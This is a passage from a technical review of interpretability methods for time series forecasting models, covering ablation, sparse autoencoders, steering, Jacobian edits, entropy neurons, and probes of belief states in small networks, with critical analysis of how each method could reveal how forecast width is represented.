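Pretrained forecasters seem to contain a good deal of such redundancy. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* (Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2026) found redundant components in the intermediate layers of several leading models, and reports that all the models studied were robust to ablation. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* compared hidden states between layers, found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar representations, and used these blocks to decide which layers to prune.

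Some components also have very small outputs. *Less is More* (2025) measured how much each attention head changes the hidden state when seven pretrained models forecast weather and electrical transformer data. In Moirai-Large, about 30% of the heads had contributions less than 1% of the size of the hidden state. In PatchTST, a smaller model included for comparison, every head contributed at least 3%.

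A component that is redundant for the centre of the forecast could still affect its width. *Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining* (2026) ranked the 12 encoder blocks of Chronos-2 by redundancy and removed the most redundant one, which slightly improved accuracy on six calibration tasks. The last block was the least redundant on average and scored below the median of the other blocks on all six tasks. The paper measured accuracy by mean absolute scaled error, which depends only on the point forecast. A block that only widened the forecast in noisy conditions would look redundant by this measure. Measuring the 10% and 90% quantiles in the same ablations would show whether any of the apparently redundant blocks affect the width.

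With a linear quantile head, only one direction in the hidden state affects the width, so a small contribution along that direction can change the width more than a large contribution in another direction.

### Ablating features in Chronos

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated properties of the input. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these properties. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state *h* as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

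*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Each direction *d*ⱼ is a feature, and *z*ⱼ is its strength for this hidden state. Most strengths are zero. To ablate a feature, the experimenter sets its strength to zero, recalculates the sum and puts the result back into the forecaster.

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained such autoencoders at six points in the largest version of Chronos-T5, which has 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, with at most 64 active at a time. Mishra labelled the features by correlating their strengths with known properties of synthetic series, including noise and high or low volatility. At block 11, in the middle of the encoder, 413 features were labelled "noise", 268 "high volatility" and 28 "low volatility". The labels are rough, and 82.8% of the features across all six points received none.

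Mishra then ran 392 single-feature ablations on electricity transformer data, at three points in the encoder. Every one of them raised the CRPS. In a further test, the experiment removed the features cumulatively:

| Encoder block | Features | Median rise in CRPS, one feature removed | Largest rise | CRPS from start to end of cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
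| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 (last) | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

The 200 ablations in the larger run had almost identical effects, with a mean of 2.37 and a standard deviation of 0.03. It would be surprising if 200 different features were all equally important, so Mishra's conclusion that the forecast uses every feature tested is doubtful.

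A more likely explanation is that the autoencoder itself damages the forecast. Its sum only approximates the hidden state, so putting the sum back changes the forecast even if no feature is missing. The measured effect then has two parts:

rise in CRPS = cost of the approximation + cost of removing the feature

If the approximation raises CRPS by about 2.37 and the features hardly matter, every ablation in the larger run will appear to raise CRPS by nearly the same amount. Comparing each ablation with a forecast from the complete sum would cancel the approximation's effect. Mishra compares each ablation with the "original" CRPS and doesn't say whether the original forecast included the approximation.

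We therefore have to infer that it did not, but the cumulative results support this. If removing one feature raised the CRPS by 2.37, removing 200 should raise it by at least as much, but it went from 3.59 to 3.58. The three smaller runs also start at different values, 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62. If they used the same test windows, as the description suggests, an unaltered forecast would have nearly the same CRPS in all three. In that case, the starting values must already include some change that depends on the layer, either the approximation or the removal of the first feature.

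On this reading, the unaltered forecast in the larger run would have a CRPS of about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.22. The most surprising result was that removing 64 features from the last encoder block improved the CRPS to 2.73. That would still be more than twice the CRPS of the unaltered forecast, so the ablation would have undone only part of the error the autoencoder added. Mishra instead suggests that these features are useful in other domains and slightly harmful on transformer data. The larger run, with four times as many test windows, showed no notable improvement.

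The improvement could also be partly due to the smaller runs estimating the CRPS from only four sampled futures. With the usual formula, so few samples favour forecasts that are too narrow. For standard normal outcomes and four samples, a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.63 gets the best expected score, 0.676, compared with 0.705 for the correct forecast. An ablation that only narrowed a correct forecast by a third would therefore seem to improve it. This bias is too small to explain the whole drop from 3.62 to 2.73.

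Some features in the earlier layers clearly matter. At block 11, the largest effect was about 30 times the median, and removing 64 features together raised the CRPS nearly tenfold, so the results there can't be explained by a constant increase in CRPS whichever feature is removed. However, Mishra reports the effects by layer, not by label, so we don't know whether the volatility and noise features are among the important ones. The CRPS also couldn't show whether removing them changes the forecast's width.

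The same autoencoders could answer that question with a different calculation. Instead of replacing the hidden state with the approximate sum, the experimenter can subtract a single feature from the original state:

new *h* = *h* − *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

This leaves the approximation error out of the experiment. If the feature is inactive, *z*ⱼ is zero and the forecast stays exactly the same, which provides a check on the software. The experimenter would then choose features whose strength rises with the noise in matched histories, subtract them, and see whether the width responds less to the noise.

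*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the input series rather than to the forecaster's hidden states. It changes a feature, converts the result back into a series and gives that to the forecaster, which requires no access to the network's internal computation. This shows how the forecast responds to a change in the input, but not which hidden states produce the response.

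### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to the hidden state:

new *h* = *h* + α*v*

To find a direction for noise, the experimenter can average the hidden states of many noisy histories and subtract the average for matched, quieter histories. Adding this difference, scaled by α, to a hidden state should widen the forecast, and subtracting it should narrow the forecast. Any sufficiently large change will disturb the forecast, so the experimenter should try several values of α and compare the results with those from random directions of the same length.

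For a linear quantile head, one can calculate the effect at the last hidden state in advance. If *w*₁₀, *w*₅₀ and *w*₉₀ are the weight vectors of the three quantiles, then

change in normalised width = α(*w*₉₀ − *w*₁₀) · *v*

change in normalised median = α*w*₅₀ · *v*

If the first product is 0.4 and the second is 0.3 at α = 1, steering with α = 2 widens the forecast by 0.8 and raises its median by 0.6, so this direction changes more than uncertainty. Subtracting the component of *v* along *w*₅₀ removes the effect on the median but may also change the effect on the width.

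*Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* derived steering directions for trend and periodicity from the models' hidden states. These concepts mainly describe the path of the forecast. A similar experiment on uncertainty would need a direction for noise and measurements of the outer quantiles.

If steering along a direction widens the forecast, the later layers respond to that direction, but real noise may not move the hidden state along it. For example, adding *w*₉₀ − *w*₁₀ to the last hidden state always changes the width, even in a forecaster that otherwise gives every series the same width.

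### Edits that produce a missing response

To explain the gap between probes and forecasts described at the start, Yang and colleagues compared what a hidden state can produce with what the input makes it produce. The median accessibility of a property (the probe's correlation relative to the reference observer's) was 0.982, while the median forecast response was 0.46. For oscillation frequency, models with more readable hidden states also responded more strongly (rank correlation 0.92), but the best response was only 0.64.

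To find out whether the later layers could produce the right response, Yang and colleagues calculated an edit for each history:

1. They changed one property of the history, such as the trend slope, and calculated the correct change Δ over the next 16 steps.
2. At a chosen layer, they calculated how each of the 16 forecast values responds to a small change in each entry of the hidden state. These numbers form a matrix *J*, the Jacobian.
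3. They found a small edit *v* for which *Jv* is close to Δ.
4. They added a multiple of *v* to the hidden state, ran the remaining layers and measured the actual change in the forecast.

The formula for the edit is

*v* = *J*ᵀ(*JJ*ᵀ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δ

where the small constant λ prevents extremely large edits. They measured the result by its gain, which is 1 if the part of the change that follows the correct pattern has the right size, and by its error, which is 0 for a perfect response and 1 if the forecast doesn't change at all.

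| Edit | Median gain | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated separately for each history | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Restricted to a few directions shared by all histories | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Predicted from the original hidden state | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The edits in the first row worked for all 63 combinations of model and property. However, Yang and colleagues often applied only a fraction of the edit and scaled up the resulting change. The median fraction across models and layers was 0.19 for oscillation frequency and 0.11 for seasonal dependence. The results therefore show that the layers respond correctly to small edits, but they don't always show that the full edit would produce the full response.

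A typical model needed 16 shared directions to keep 90% of the gain. The last row of the table is a harder test, because a linear readout predicted the edit without being given the correct response. In 56 of the 63 combinations, the readout did better than one average direction used for all histories, and the average direction had a median gain of only 0.23. So the original hidden state contains some information about which edit is needed.

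Yang and colleagues then measured how the changed input moved the hidden state. This movement was almost perpendicular to the calculated edit, with a median cosine similarity of 0.028. To a first approximation, 99.6% of its squared length lay in directions that have no effect on the forecast.

These two figures are less striking than they seem. The experiment covered at least 1,536 entries of the hidden state but only 16 forecast values, so about 99% or more of a random movement would have no effect either. The cosine would be small even for a perfect response, because the calculated edit lies in the directions that affect the forecast. If only 0.4% of a movement's squared length lies in those directions, its cosine with the edit can be at most √0.004, or about 0.06. The gain that the same approximation predicts for the actual movement is more informative, and its median was 0.28. The input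 did move the hidden state in directions that affect the forecast, but typically not far enough or not in the right combination.

As a control, Yang and colleagues shuffled the targets, giving each history the correct change for a different history, and calculated new edits. The median number of shared directions needed was 16 for both the correct and the shuffled targets, and the number needed was identical for both in 51 of the 63 combinations. The small number of directions is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents a particular property. It seems to be a general feature of how the later layers turn hidden states into forecasts.

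Two other results show that a forecast can depend on more than the hidden states under study. TimesFM-3 had the best response to trend slope, 1.01, but its slope accessibility was only 0.37. It removes strong trends before the layers and restores them afterwards, much as other models remove and restore the scale. When Yang and colleagues switched this step off, accessibility rose to at least 0.998. TimesFM-2.5 has two output heads on the same layers. The head trained to predict the median had a response to trend slope of 0.92, and the one trained to predict the mean had a response of 0.65, so the same hidden states can lead to different responses.

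Yang and colleagues also found the gap between accessibility and response when they added trends and sine waves to real transformer data, although its size depended on the data. The median gain for trends was negative on the transformer data, but for strong trends it reached 0.89 on electricity data and 0.71 on weather data.

### What these edits leave open about width

In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues varied seven properties: trend slope, oscillation frequency, growth rate, damping rate, pulse duration, dependence on recent values, and dependence on seasonal values. They never varied the noise level, in this comparison or any other.

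They also scored only the centre of the forecast, so their results don't show whether the same gap exists for width. They used the median for Chronos-2 and the two TimesFM models, the mean of the distribution for Toto, and the average of 64 sampled futures for Moirai and Sundial. The other three models output only a point forecast.

Yang and colleagues also checked quantiles for Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, comparing the edited forecast with the model's own forecast for the changed history. The median change in the coverage of the 50% interval was −0.1 percentage points with the predicted edits and −1.5 points with random edits of the same length. For a well-centred normal forecast, these changes would correspond to intervals about 0.2% and 3.5% narrower. However, these are medians over many runs, in which wider and narrower intervals can cancel out, and a change in the centre also affects coverage.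 The results suggest that edits aimed at the centre did little harm to the interval, but they don't show that an edit can control its width.

Some of the existing histories could already be used to test the width. In a mean-reverting series without measurement error, raising the dependence on the previous value from 0.85 to 0.90 while keeping the same shocks should widen the forecast for step 16 by 19%. Comparing the outer quantiles for the two histories would show whether the model's forecast widens by that much.

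The method for calculating edits would also work for width with a different target. The experimenter would double the noise in a history, calculate the correct change in the widths, Δ*W*, and look for an edit that satisfies two conditions:

*J*_W *v* = Δ*W* and *J*_M *v* = 0

Here *J*_W and *J*_M describe how small changes in the hidden state affect the widths and the medians. The second condition keeps the edit from moving the medians. If the edit works, the later layers can change the widths without moving the medians. The experimenter would then multiply *J*_W by the change in the hidden state that the extra noise caused. A result close to Δ*W* would mean that the noise affects the widths through this layer. A result near zero, together with a successful edit, would be the same gap that Yang and colleagues found for other properties.

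### Neurons that act through normalisation

Most of these methods look for components that push the forecast in a particular direction. A component can also change a model's confidence by altering the size of the whole hidden state. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works in those models.

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities in proportion to their exponentials. Before calculating the logits, it normalises the last hidden state by dividing it by a measure of its size. Some neurons add a large vector in a direction that the output weights map to almost zero. The vector has little direct effect on the logits, but it makes the hidden state larger, so normalisation shrinks everything else. This moves the logits closer together and makes the probabilities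 more even. For example, two tokens with logits of 2 and 0 have probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the neuron increases the size of the hidden state by a factor of √2, the logits become 1.41 and 0, and the first token is still the more likely one, but its probability falls to 80%.

Researchers call these entropy neurons, because entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron to its average value and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated this while holding the divisor in the normalisation at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the loss changed by about the same amount both times. For six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the divisor held fixed. They found similar neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Methods that calculate only a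 component's direct contribution to the logits would easily miss these neurons. Bao and colleagues include such a method in their tools for forecasters.

One of the neurons reduces the model's confidence when a text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on sequences of 100 tokens repeated once. During the repetition, capping the neuron's activation at its earlier average cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

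In a forecaster with a binned head, such a neuron could change the width without moving the centre. Suppose the bins are evenly spaced and the forecast is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Apart from a constant, the logit of the bin at *y*ₖ is

−(*y*ₖ − μ)² / (2σ²)

Dividing all the logits of a normal distribution by *c* keeps the mean the same and changes the variance from σ² to *c*σ². To double the width, the neuron would have to make the divisor four times as large. If the distribution is skewed, the median may also move.

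An inspector could look for entropy neurons in Chronos-T5 as follows:

1. Check that the decoder normalises its last hidden state before the output weights, and find the directions to which these weights hardly respond.
2. Measure how much of each last-layer neuron's output lies in those directions, and select the neurons with the largest share.
3. Set each selected neuron to its average value, and calculate the new width and median for the first forecast step from the bin probabilities.
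4. Repeat the ablation with the original divisor in the normalisation.
5. Do the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

If the width changes in step 3 but hardly changes in step 4, the neuron acts through the normalisation. The first forecast step is the best place to test this, because the model outputs its whole distribution there without sampling. Selecting neurons may be harder than in a language model, because neighbouring bins usually have similar probabilities. Their output weights are probably similar too, so many directions may have little effect on the logits.

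Such a neuron might not respond to uncertainty. To find out, the inspector would have to check that its activity changes with the noise in matched histories, and that ablating it makes the width respond less to that noise. A series that repeats the same cycle exactly, analogous to repeated text, is another useful input. If a neuron widens the forecast there, removing it should narrow the forecast around a continuation of the cycle.

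Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move predictions towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training data. In Pythia 410M, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to those frequencies. An equivalent neuron in a forecaster would move every forecast towards the overall distribution of normalised values. This would change the forecast's centre as well as its width. The inspector could detect it by comparing the bin probabilities with the bin frequencies in the training data.

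A larger normalisation divisor would affect direct quantile heads differently. If a linear head follows the normalisation, doubling the divisor halves the distance between each quantile and its constant term in the head. With constants of zero, a median of 1 would become 0.5 and a width of 2 would become 1, so the forecast would shift as well as narrow. A neuron that widens a binned forecast could therefore narrow a quantile forecast, and an inspector can't infer the direction of the effect from the language-model results.

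## Try the methods on small models with a known correct answer

If an edit doesn't change the width of a pretrained model's forecasts, the model may not use the edited component, or the edit may have missed the right one. Trying the same tools first on a small network trained on a simulated process can show which is more likely. For a simple process, one can compute the exact posterior (the correct probabilities for the hidden state given the history) and from it the correct forecast. If a network's forecasts are right at every step but a probe finds no uncertainty in the network, the probe has missed something. A probe can also succeed on an untrained network, or find a direction that the network ignores. Experiments on small networks have produced all three errors.

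### Choose a process whose correct width depends on the data

The local-level model is a poor choice for testing variance probes, even though the Kalman filter gives its exact posterior. The variance of the next observation settles at 2.618 whatever the observed values are, so a probe can match it with the constant term *b* alone, without using the hidden states. Including the first few steps doesn't help, because there the variance depends only on the position in the sequence, which most transformers receive as an input.

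Removing some observations at random makes the probe's target vary. Each missing value adds 1 to the variance, so it reaches 6.618 after four missing values in a row, and one new observation lowers it to 2.849. The correct width still depends only on which values are missing, so the inspector should compare the probe with a second probe that receives only the pattern of missing values.

In a process with hidden regimes, the correct width depends on the values themselves. Take the calm and rough days again, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, but let the type of day be hidden. Suppose both types are equally likely at first and each continues the next day with probability 95%. After one observed value *y*, Bayes' rule gives

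P(rough | *y*) = P(rough) p(*y* | rough) / (P(rough) p(*y* | rough) + P(calm) p(*y* | calm))

| Observed value | Probability that today is rough | Probability that tomorrow is rough | Correct width for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 28% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 7.3 |

Repeating this calculation for every new value gives the exact posterior for a history of any length.

Stochastic volatility is a similar process in which the noise level drifts continuously. Its posterior has no such simple formula, but a particle filter can approximate it closely by simulating many possible volatility paths and weighting each one by how well it fits the observed values.

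### A small transformer trained on stochastic volatility

*Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility* trained networks on the returns of six simulated assets. Each return is normal with mean zero and variance exp(*h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ is the asset's log-volatility:

*r*ₜ = exp(*h*ₜ/2) εₜ

*h*ₜ₊₁ = μ + *A*(*h*ₜ − μ) + ηₜ

The matrix *A* passes volatility from one asset to another in a slow cycle, and η adds random shocks. The networks receive only the returns.

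The main network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and hidden states of 64 numbers. Each asset is one token that holds its last 21 returns. The network applies a linear map to these returns, divides the result by its length, and adds a vector that identifies the asset. It then applies attention and a feed-forward layer. The comparison network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each asset separately.

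Both networks output one positive number per asset, a forecast of the next squared return, which estimates the variance but doesn't give a full distribution. Assuming normal returns, one could convert this estimate into an 80% interval 2.56 standard deviations wide, but the paper doesn't test the coverage of such intervals. The correct distribution also has slightly heavier tails than a normal one, because 21 returns aren't enough to determine the volatility exactly.

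The training loss was either the squared error or the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Ridge probes (linear probes with a penalty on large weights) then predicted the next log-volatility from the final hidden states. The table gives the median R² over ten training runs for a cycle of 365 steps and an exponential output function. In the last column, the network's own output weights replace the probe's.

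| Network | Training loss | Probe | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Log-likelihood | 0.907 | 0.898 |
| Transformer | Squared error | 0.879 | 0.754 |
| MLP | Log-likelihood | 0.899 | 0.890 |
| MLP | Squared error | 0.803 | 0.754 |

The MLP does almost as well as the transformer under the log-likelihood, so recovering the volatility hardly requires combining the assets. With squared error, the output weights do clearly worse than the probe. The paper concludes that the hidden states still contain the volatility but the output head extracts it poorly.

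The score of 0.907 is hard to judge because the paper compares the probes only with the true log-volatility, not with an exact or approximate filter. The networks' average absolute errors, around 0.9, suggest that log-volatility had a variance of roughly 2 across the windows. With that variance, a filter given the true process and all six assets would reach an R² of about 0.95, and the logarithm of the mean squared return in the window would alone reach about 0.92. The hidden states may therefore contain little more than a rolling average of squared returns. These estimates are uncertain, partly because the text gives the shocks a standard deviation of 0.02, while a figure caption that mentions a fixed bug gives 0.002. Running a particle filter on the same windows would provide a proper standard for comparison.

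The stage at which the probe succeeds depends on the length of the cycle. With cycles of 178 and 365 steps, most of the rise in R² comes at the normalisation step (division by length), and later stages add little. With cycles of 30 and 90 steps, the feed-forward layer contributes substantially. With a cycle of 21 steps, the same length as the window, R² stays near zero until the network adds the vector that identifies the asset, then jumps to almost 1. If every window starts at the same point of the cycle, each asset has nearly the same volatility at the end of every window. The probe can then predict volatility from the asset's identity alone, so its nearly perfect score is not evidence that the network estimates volatility from returns.

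For long cycles, the paper describes the early computation as an explicit filter:

estimated *h* = (*xW* / ‖*xW*‖) *B*

Here *x* is the window of returns, *W* is the learned map and *B* contains the probe's weights. As printed, this formula can't measure volatility, because multiplying all the returns by 10 multiplies both *xW* and its length by 10. The software probably also adds a constant vector *b* to *xW* before the division. If *b* has length 1 and is perpendicular to *xW*, the component along *b* after the division is

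1 / √(1 + ‖*xW*‖²)

This value is 0.71 when *xW* has length 1 and 0.32 when it has length 3, so a linear probe can recover the size of the returns from it. The constant vector would also explain why the R² is −0.004 when the raw returns are divided by their length without the learned map, since that version has no such vector.

The first intervention replaced the output head of the networks trained on squared error with a readout based on the probe. For the three cycle lengths listed, the average absolute error fell by 0.7% to 5.3% for the transformer and by 1.2% to 3.9% for the MLP, but the squared error did not improve consistently. The lower absolute error is weak evidence of better variance estimates, because a readout can reduce it just by forecasting lower values. For a normal return, the forecast of the squared return that minimizes average absolute error is only 0.455 times the true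 variance.

The second intervention removed the hidden state's component along the probe's direction, one stage at a time. Removing it just after the division by length raised the forecast error most and lowered the probe's scores at later stages, although they partly recovered in the feed-forward layer. Removing it after attention or after the feed-forward layer barely changed the forecast. This is surprising because the output head is linear and has to get the volatility from the last hidden state. The head must be using mostly directions other than the one the probe found.

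### Belief states and the directions a network uses

Hidden Markov processes allow a stricter test. In such a process, a hidden state changes at random among a few values, and each observed symbol depends on the current state. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the possible hidden states, using Bayes' rule to update them after each symbol.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible points form a fractal. A linear map from the transformer's final-layer activations reproduced this fractal. The fit improved during training, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers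 shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

They also tested a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the represented beliefs followed the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities. The match appeared only when they combined the hidden states of all layers. Two forecasting models can likewise have the same one-step width but different widths further ahead. Independent noise with a variance of 2.618 has the same one-step width as the local-level model, but five steps ahead its variance is still 2.618, while the local-level model's is 6.618. A probe for the one-step width therefore cannot show whether a network distinguishes the two.

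Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses its belief states. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same trained network. They fitted probes for the belief state, edited the hidden states to move each probe's reading to a chosen belief, and compared the new forecast with the correct one for that belief. As a reference, they also trained directions on the results of interventions.

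| Source of the directions | Squared error in reading the belief | Squared error of the forecast after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe read the beliefs about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, yet edits along its directions had virtually no effect on the output. The formula for a probe's weights explains how this can happen. Along a principal direction of the hidden states, the weight is

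covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*)

where λ is the penalty and *n* is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe relies mainly on the direction that hardly varies. With λ/*n* = 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.01. In the trained network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Variation that small is probably rounding error.

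Testing the probe on unseen sequences did not reveal the fault, because the ordinary probe still read the beliefs more accurately there. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions. Someone inspecting a forecaster could choose the penalty for which edits along the probe's direction change the forecast's width by closest to the intended amount. The theory doesn't guarantee that any penalty will find the right direction. In their second test, on the language model Llama-2-7B, the best ridge probe removed only about half of the intervention error.

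*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) also supports the view that trained networks use belief states. It inserted the belief from a different sequence into the hidden states. The resulting predictions matched those of the exact Bayesian filter almost as closely as the unaltered network's predictions did.

Probes can also recover beliefs from an untrained model. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on four-state processes whose symbols revealed the hidden state easily, moderately or hardly at all. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777, respectively. But probes on an untrained transformer did about as well, and a probe that received only the last four symbols did as well or better. In these processes, a few recent symbols evidently determine most of the belief.

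A network can forecast well by relying on such a window of recent observations. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state process. Its attention fell mostly on recent symbols, and its output weights closely matched those of the best linear predictor that uses the last eight symbols. An inspector needs a process in which older observations matter to distinguish this method from a filter that carries state probabilities forward. A long gap in the observations would work, because during the gap the earlier values are the only evidence about the state.

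### Proofs that a network could compute a filter

A proof by construction shows that some set of weights would make a network compute a filter, but not that training finds those weights.

Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, give such a proof for linear systems with known parameters. Their transformer has one attention layer and receives its own earlier estimates together with the observations. From the estimate and observation at each recent step, it computes the next estimate *x̃*ᵢ that a Kalman update would produce. It then averages these candidates with weights proportional to

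exp(−β‖*x̃*ᵢ − *x̃*ₜ‖²)

where *x̃*ₜ is the latest candidate. With a large enough β, the average stays as close to the Kalman estimate as one likes, at all times. For the local-level example, a memory of ten steps and a maximum error of 0.1, their formula gives a β of about 4,800. A candidate only 0.05 away from the latest one then has less than a hundred-thousandth of its weight. Attention therefore contributes almost nothing, and the Kalman update that Goel and Bartlett wrote into the weights does the work. The construction also uses a fixed gain and produces only the state estimate, without its variance.

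*Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024) describes a construction that also stores the covariance. The paper states that this construction proves what a transformer can represent but doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn it.

*Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) proves that fitting a two-layer linear model to a single trajectory makes its hidden representation approximate the Kalman state estimates, up to a linear change of coordinates. A linear probe could then approximately recover those estimates. The theorem covers only linear models, and it addresses the state estimate but not its variance.

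Experiments on trained networks often have the same limitation. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) trained two kinds of network on 10,000 random linear systems and compared them with the Kalman filter. Both the training loss and the comparison used only point-forecast error, so a network could match the filter perfectly on that measure without representing the width of the forecast distribution.

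*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) studies a related case, in which a transformer must infer a linear model from examples in its context. In a similar setting, *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that a trained transformer approximated the Bayes-optimal prediction, but less closely as the number of dimensions and the number of components in the prior increased.

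### Networks trained to output posterior predictions

Another line of work trains a network to output the whole correct distribution. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, the family from which TabPFN-TS takes its name. The developer chooses a prior, which is a recipe for generating datasets, draws many datasets from it, and trains the network to predict held-out values from the rest of each dataset. The expected loss is

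E[−log *q*(*y*)] = entropy of the correct distribution + KL(correct distribution, *q*)

The KL divergence measures how far the network's output *q* is from the correct distribution and is zero when they are equal. Training can reduce only the second term, so minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the expected divergence from the correct distribution, as *ZEUS* (2025) explains. This holds for datasets drawn from the chosen prior.

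*Universal priors* (2026) compared a pretrained transformer's point estimates with those of the exact Bayesian estimator, using priors simple enough for the exact answer to be computed, and found them very close. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) compared uncertainties instead. They drew a new five-state hidden Markov process for every sequence and gave the network the process's parameters at the start. At the training length of 20 steps, the entropy of the network's probabilities differed from the correct entropy by an average of 0.000075 bits. At 50 steps, the difference was 0.029 bits.

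A variant without attention in its last two layers was off by only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, but by 1.79 bits at 50. The two networks would have seemed almost equally good if tested only at the training length.

The very small errors need independent confirmation. In a later comparison of architectures, a transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. Two other reported figures are inconsistent with each other. A KL divergence of 0.00011 implies an average total variation distance of at most 0.015 under either common definition, but the paper gives 0.018.

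In the architecture comparison, Mamba, a recurrent network whose memory updates depend on the input, matched the correct entropy to within 0.024 bits. Yet a linear probe on its final hidden states predicted that entropy with an R² of only 0.40. Entropy is a nonlinear function of the beliefs, so the hidden states can contain everything needed to compute it even when a linear probe can't recover it. It would be better to probe for the beliefs and calculate the entropy from them.

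The same paper's regression task is closer to forecasting because its outcomes are continuous. The network saw six noisy examples of a linear relationship and predicted the next value with a binned head. Its average KL divergence from the correct normal distribution was 0.034. A predicted width about a fifth too large or too small would produce that divergence, but errors in the centre could too, so checking the model's uncertainty requires comparing its quantiles with the correct ones.

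### From small networks to pretrained forecasters

The best reason to expect these findings to apply to large forecasters is that small networks minimise similar losses. On average over the training series, both the negative log-likelihood and the pinball loss are lowest when the forecast matches the posterior prediction. A large forecaster can therefore reduce its loss by inferring the noise level from the context, as a small network can. Large language models can do this kind of inference without training on the specific process. Dai and colleagues gave 12 of them, with up to 8 billion parameters, symbols from 75 hidden Markov processes. The models' predictions generally approached the optimal ones as the context grew.

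Models that make similar predictions may use different mechanisms. A small network trained on one process can store that process's parameters in its weights, whereas a pretrained forecaster has to infer them from the context. Dai and colleagues found that a simple window explained their small transformer, but no single algorithm matched the language models in every setting. They also found that early layers of the language models contained information that the later computation bypassed.

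*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more realistic experiment. A language model was trained on text whose generator moved between eight hidden states, and a ridge probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs. But the R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen the same eight states equally often, without the rules for moving between them, so most of the score came from recognising the current state, which is simpler than filtering.

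Interventions on large models are also harder to interpret. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) notes that belief states contain the next-token probabilities, so editing a belief could work just by changing those probabilities. The paper addresses this by steering beliefs in directions that leave the next-token probabilities unchanged. The same problem could arise in a forecasting model if a hidden-state direction for noise also contained the width of the model's reported one-step forecast.

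The correct answer depends on the training data. In the calm-and-rough example, a value of 3 raises the probability of a rough day from 50% to 95%. If only 5% of days in the pretraining data were rough, the same value would raise it to 49%. A forecaster that had learned the 5% rate perfectly would produce a narrower interval than the inspector's reference forecast and would seem to respond too weakly to the noise. Outsiders rarely know the pretraining mixture well enough to correct for this.

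Large forecasters normalise the context, process it in patches and often output quantiles, whereas most of the small networks studied so far process one symbol at a time and output probabilities. Training a small forecaster on a known mixture of simulated processes, with the large model's input format and output head, could remove some of these differences. The inspector could then compute the exact posterior under that mixture, use it to choose the probe's penalty and the layer to edit, and apply the same settings to the large model on the same series.
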